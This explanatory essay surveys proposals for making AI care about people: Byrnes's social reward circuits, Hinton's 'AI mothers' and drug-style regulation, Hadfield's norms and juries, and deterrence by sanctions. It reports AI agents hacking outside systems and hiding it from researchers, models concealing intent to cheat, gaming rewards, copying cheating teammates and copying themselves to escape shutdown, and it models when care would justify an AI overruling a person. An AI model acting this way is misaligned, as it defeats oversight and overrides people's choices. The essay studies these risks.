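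One reader proposed making AIs risk-averse and paying them to cooperate, so that an uncertain attempt to seize power would never be worth it. This relies on external reward instead of a built-in social motive. Byrnes replied that if people checked the AI's plans, it would earn its pay by proposing plans that sounded good. If they did not check, it could take whatever it wanted without being paid.

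### What is known and what has been built

The best-established part of the proposal is that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem can produce innate drives. In mammals, one group of hypothalamic neurons responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, making food rewarding and reducing sensitivity to pain. Studies of rodents have found other groups of hypothalamic neurons that control innate social behaviour.

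Byrnes is less confident about the more specific parts of his proposal. He considers the innate detectors, the predictors and the two brain systems "rock-solid", feels fairly good about the empathetic simulation, and calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified. Other researchers would dispute some of the parts he is sure of. In the discussion of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says it is controversial whether the brain does reinforcement learning. In his view, it does if the term covers any process in which animals tend to repeat what worked, but not if it covers only the algorithms in current AI research.

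Nobody has located the neurons for the "thinking of a person" signal or the friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes guesses that both are in the hypothalamus. He suggests that researchers first find the brain's innate face detector, then trace its connections and study each target. He cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed a trapped rat only when the two were on friendly terms. These results are consistent with his circuit, but he acknowledges a simpler explanation, that rats find the sound of a happy rat rewarding. In a preprint he updated in May 2026, he still describes the proposal as a sketch.

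Byrnes has not built an agent with these rewards. His notes divide the task into three parts:

- The AI needs concepts of human emotions that the reward function can read. Programmers might find and label them inside a trained network, or give the AI emotions of its own to learn from.
- It must use those concepts when it encounters people, which would require detectors for faces and voices and probably a reward for paying attention to people.
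- The concepts must then trigger the social rewards. Watching videos of people could support Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would require conversations in which people react to the AI itself.

Byrnes leans towards finding and labelling the concepts, but says this would work better with a full model of human emotions, which nobody has. The closest working systems are much simpler. For example, Yoshida and Man's agents read a single need from five numbers.

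Even an exact copy of the circuit might not make an AI kind. A commenter on the 2022 proposal argued that people become trustworthy through decades of caring for others, negotiating with them and being judged by them, which would be very hard to reproduce. The proposal's author replied that young children and chimpanzees already help others, so experience may only refine innate abilities. That is a reasonable defence of innate helpfulness, but people still do not trust young children with important responsibilities. Byrnes also warns that the same drives could have different effects in an AI that did not grow up in a human body and culture, at human speed.

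He next plans to study how innate drives of different strengths lead to different personalities, because he wants to know why some people seek the truth while others say what their listeners want to hear. One reader warned that there is little research linking personality to genes or brain circuits, so he may have almost nothing to build on.

### Gaming a reward that reads thoughts

A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts gives the agent an incentive to change them, much as some language models learned to hide their intent to cheat. Byrnes's account of sympathy suggests that people do something similar when they look away from a suffering friend or decide that the friend deserves to suffer. People can also enjoy imagining that others admire them for good deeds they never do.

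Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that the more closely an agent's motives fit its reward function, the more it will exploit the function's errors. An AI with Sympathy Reward could look away from people's needs or misread them, as a coupled agent could. It might also be able to rewrite its predictors, whereas people have little direct control over their own brain circuits.

An agent does not always want more reward, however. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would be highly rewarding, because they do not want to become addicts. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the reward. An AI that already cared about people might similarly refuse to disable the predictors that made it care. Byrnes thinks that his plans, if they worked at all, would still work for an AI that could modify itself, but says he has not considered this carefully.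 The outcome could depend on whether the AI valued its sympathy, as most people do, or wanted to be rid of it, as an addict might want to be rid of a craving.

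## Building in care or relying on norms and institutions

Byrnes is looking for a reward function that would make a future AI kind. Geoffrey Hinton wants the same result but leaves others to work out how to achieve it. He expects people to lose the ability to control AI, so he thinks developers must make it care about people before then. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield starts from human societies, which get self-interested people to behave well without giving them all the same preferences. She would build AI that can learn a community's standards and use them to justify its actions.

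### Hinton's AI mothers

In August 2025, Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that companies were wrong to try to keep AI submissive. He said that systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restraint. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that he expected any smart AI to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him as calling for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants".

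Hinton returned to the conference in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had hacked into outside systems. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that Hinton thought developers must make AI care about people more than it cares about itself, and that they might succeed "because we're still in control".

Hinton's requests to lawmakers do not depend on AI caring about anyone. After a closed briefing for US senators in September, he said that Congress might have only a year left to act. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wants independent government evaluators to test models. He also told *The Atlantic* that senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines are safe enough to sell. *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of an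 interview he gave on 6 October, describes how this would work: before releasing a model, a developer would have to gather evidence that it was safe and submit that evidence for independent assessment. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

Hinton said on One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop* that he saw no chance of stopping AI, and he compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

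On 20 October 2026, Hinton returned to the maternal analogy at a science festival in Tenerife. EFE's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts it with another comparison, in which AI is a tiger cub that may eat its owners when it grows up. This time, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last once the system could rewrite its own code. He was sure that AI needs one, and told *The Telegraph* that "we're toast" if developers fail to make it care about people.

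### Whether the instinct would last

In 2025 Hinton had been more hopeful. He argued that most AI mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. They would judge the change by what they already cared about, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug.

That argument covers only changes whose effects the AI foresees. An AI might rewrite itself many times to become faster or more capable, and any rewrite could accidentally damage its concern for people. If each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of leaving that concern intact, the chance that it survived 1,000 rewrites would be about 37%. The AI could check its work, but it might also have changed the component that does the checking.

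Hinton said that most AIs would want to keep the instinct, not that all would. A few that lost it, or never had it, could do great harm unless the others restrained them. The argument also doesn't help developers create the instinct, because an AI can only want to keep an instinct it already has.

### What the analogy leaves out

Hinton has said that it is not clear to him how to build maternal instincts into AI. To turn the idea into a reward function, a programmer would have to decide who counts as the baby, which signs reveal the baby's needs, and how much those needs weigh against the AI's other goals. The analogy gives a partial answer about the weighting, since Hinton wants AI to put people before itself, but it could mislead the programmer about who counts as the baby. Mothers usually care far more about their own children than about other people's, and an AI that felt this way about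 its owner might harm strangers for the owner's benefit.

The analogy does identify a real gap between understanding people and caring about them. In Hinton's example, someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a smarter one would realise that the request was meant to make the world better for them. But understanding this helps only if the AI is motivated to act on it, and Hinton says that present systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal they are given. Yoshida and Man's simulations showed the same gap on a small scale, since agents that could see a partner's hunger but were not coupled to it rarely passed food.

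Coupling is probably the closest anyone has come to building a maternal instinct, and it works in worlds with one partner and one need. Balogh's child network learned to care from a mother, but it could still have an incentive to switch her off.

Hinton noted that mothers have instincts to look after their babies and also feel social pressure to do so. If mothers need both, his example is weaker evidence that instinct alone would be enough for a machine.

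### Who decides what is good for people

Fortune (2025) quotes Hinton as saying of superintelligent AI, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get her out of bed by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives or what medicine it takes. An AI that cared for people in this way might meet all their needs and still make every important decision for them.

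The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the proposal for a related reason. She called it the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton later acknowledged part of the danger, saying in September 2026 that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but would often take control anyway "because that's the way to get stuff done".

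Some alignment research tries to make a helper care about what people want without assuming it already knows what that is. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), describes an essay by Brian Christian on the field's move from simple reward mechanisms towards relationships that resemble care. Christian finds both potential and limitations in machine caregiving. One way to examine those limitations is with an assistance game, a mathematical model that CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, helped to develop. The AI in the game tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn what they are, so it often has a reason to ask before acting.

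Suppose an AI has a plan that would be worth 10 to a person if it is what she wants and −10 if it is not. She judges plans correctly 95% of the time, whether they are good or bad, and vetoes those she thinks are bad. If p is the AI's confidence that the plan is good, the expected values are

acting alone = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

asking first = 10 × 0.95p − 10 × 0.05(1 − p) = 10p − 0.5

| The AI's confidence | Acting alone | Asking first |
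|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

In this example, the AI does better to ask the person until its confidence exceeds her accuracy. After that, concern for her welfare favours overruling her. Care therefore justifies paternalism here, and does so more often as the AI learns more about people. A mother overrules a toddler who wants to run into the road for the same reason.

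The designer could make the AI value the person's right to decide, separately from the results. At 99% confidence, a penalty of more than 0.4 for acting without permission would make asking the better choice. But if the stakes were a hundred times higher, the penalty would have to exceed 40. A rule that the AI must always ask would avoid this problem, but it would let people make some mistakes that the AI could have prevented. Li would presumably accept those mistakes.

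Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI who now runs the alignment company Softmax, thinks collaborative relationships between people and AI would work better than trying to instil human values. People would have more say as collaborators than as babies, but perhaps only while the AI still needs their help.

### Shared standards instead of shared preferences

In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield argues that societies align their members by classifying some behaviour as acceptable and some as unacceptable, and that people adjust what they do to fit. Hadfield calls the processes that produce these classifications "institutions", which may be as formal as a court or as informal as neighbours' complaints. The talk criticises the common approach to AI alignment, in which developers find out what individuals prefer and train models to satisfy those preferences. Researchers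 who recognise that people disagree usually try to combine their preferences. Hadfield argues that this has no sound basis in how human societies work, because they do not align people by giving them the same innate preferences, or average ones.

Suppose three neighbours would like parties on their street to end at 10 p.m., 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. The average is 12.20 a.m. If the street has settled on 11 p.m., a party that an AI planned to end at the average time would run 80 minutes past the limit the neighbours hold one another to. The neighbour who would rather dance until 4 a.m. can follow the rule without coming to like early nights. He needs to know the rule and have a reason to keep it, such as avoiding a fine or keeping his neighbours' goodwill.

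Hadfield suggests three ways to apply this to AI. Developers could build agents that are "normatively competent", meaning able to work out what a community accepts. They could use reinforcement learning to train models to justify their behaviour in ways that withstand social debate. True juries could give people democratic oversight of how models behave.

Relying on norms and institutions deals better with disagreement than Hinton's approach of building in care. An AI that cares for people as a mother does may have to guess which side of a quarrel is right, while a jury gives people a procedure for settling it themselves. People can also revise an institution's standards without redesigning the AI's motives.

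Training models to justify themselves could teach them to win debates without behaving any better. When the character-trained models that Khursheed and colleagues tested broke their rules, they had often just argued that the rules did not apply. A jury that saw only a model's arguments would have the same difficulty as the raters who preferred well-written flattery to a correct answer.

An agent that understands norms may still not follow them. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel called the agents that hacked their way out of test environments in 2026 amoral and said they did not know they were cheating. If so, better knowledge of norms might have stopped them. But OpenAI's agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope, and Hinton says that they conspired to hide what they had done from researchers. Those agents seem to have known enough about the rules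 to conceal a violation, but they lacked a sufficient reason to obey.

### Learning from a frown

Another proposal is to make AI sensitive to social correction instead of giving it a fixed list of values. No list could cover everything that matters to people, and they cannot put some of it into words. People manage without such a list partly because they notice when others are annoyed, uneasy or pleased. An AI could use faces, tone of voice and other reactions to estimate a social error, the difference between what it did and what the people around it wanted.

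Suppose a robot in a library speaks at a volume of 8 on a ten-point scale, and people's frowns lead it to estimate that they wanted 2. The error is 6, so it lowers its voice. When it later helps someone who is hard of hearing, it sees a puzzled look and speaks up. It makes both adjustments without anyone having written a rule about libraries or hearing loss. The robot would learn values gradually, as a child does, and pick up different manners in different places.

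This works only if the robot's goal system treats the error as something to reduce. Supporters of the proposal accept this, and would build in a counterpart to the human need for approval, the ability to read social signals and some prosocial goals, leaving the specific standards to be learned. The external strategy therefore needs a built-in motive too. An agent without one can recognise disapproval and carry on, like the simulated troublemaker that received 54 sanctions. The motive could be concern for others, a wish for approval, or fear of losing something that other people control, but the last two give the agent less reason to behave well when nobody is watching.

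An AI that is sensitive to correction can also learn the wrong standards. A robot that worked among people who mocked a disabled colleague might learn to join in, since the only person who objected would be outnumbered. The AI's decisions may also affect people who are not present to show disapproval. An AI that cared only about avoiding disapproval could reduce its measured error by hiding what it did, or by spending its time with people who never complain.

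### Punishing an agent stronger than its judges

Many people keep rules because breaking them has a cost. For a purely self-interested agent, breaking a rule pays when

gain > probability of detection × penalty

If an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and the penalty is 100, it will obey as long as the chance of detection is above 10%. A more capable agent might cut that chance to 5% by covering its tracks, so the penalty would have to exceed 200. It could also limit the penalty. An AI that had copied itself to other computers might lose only 30 when its owners shut down one copy, so they would need to detect more than a third of its violations to deter it.

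Hinton warned in 2025 that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets, which is a further reason for doubt. An AI that persuasive could win over the jurors, so it would not need to hide from them. Byrnes's worry that pride may depend on a balance of power therefore applies at least as strongly to sanctions.

Human institutions regularly restrain people and companies far stronger than any single enforcer. A judge cannot physically stop a large company, but its banks, suppliers and employees may stop cooperating if the judge rules against it. Norms could restrain a powerful AI in the same way while it depended on people for electricity, chips or customers. This restraint would weaken as the AI learned to do without people.

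Other AIs could also help with enforcement, since they might understand a clever violation that people would miss, but they would have to remain willing to report it. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheating once they saw the system accept it, although some models reported the fault instead. AI enforcers could therefore spread misconduct as well as prevent it, depending on what motivated them.

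The drug-style approval that Hinton favours avoids part of this problem because it would penalise companies, which governments can still fine or close. It would also require evidence while developers could still change the model. But a medicine has the same effects outside a trial, whereas some language models already reason about whether they are being tested. A regulator could confirm that a model behaves well in tests without learning whether it cares about people or behaves well only to pass.
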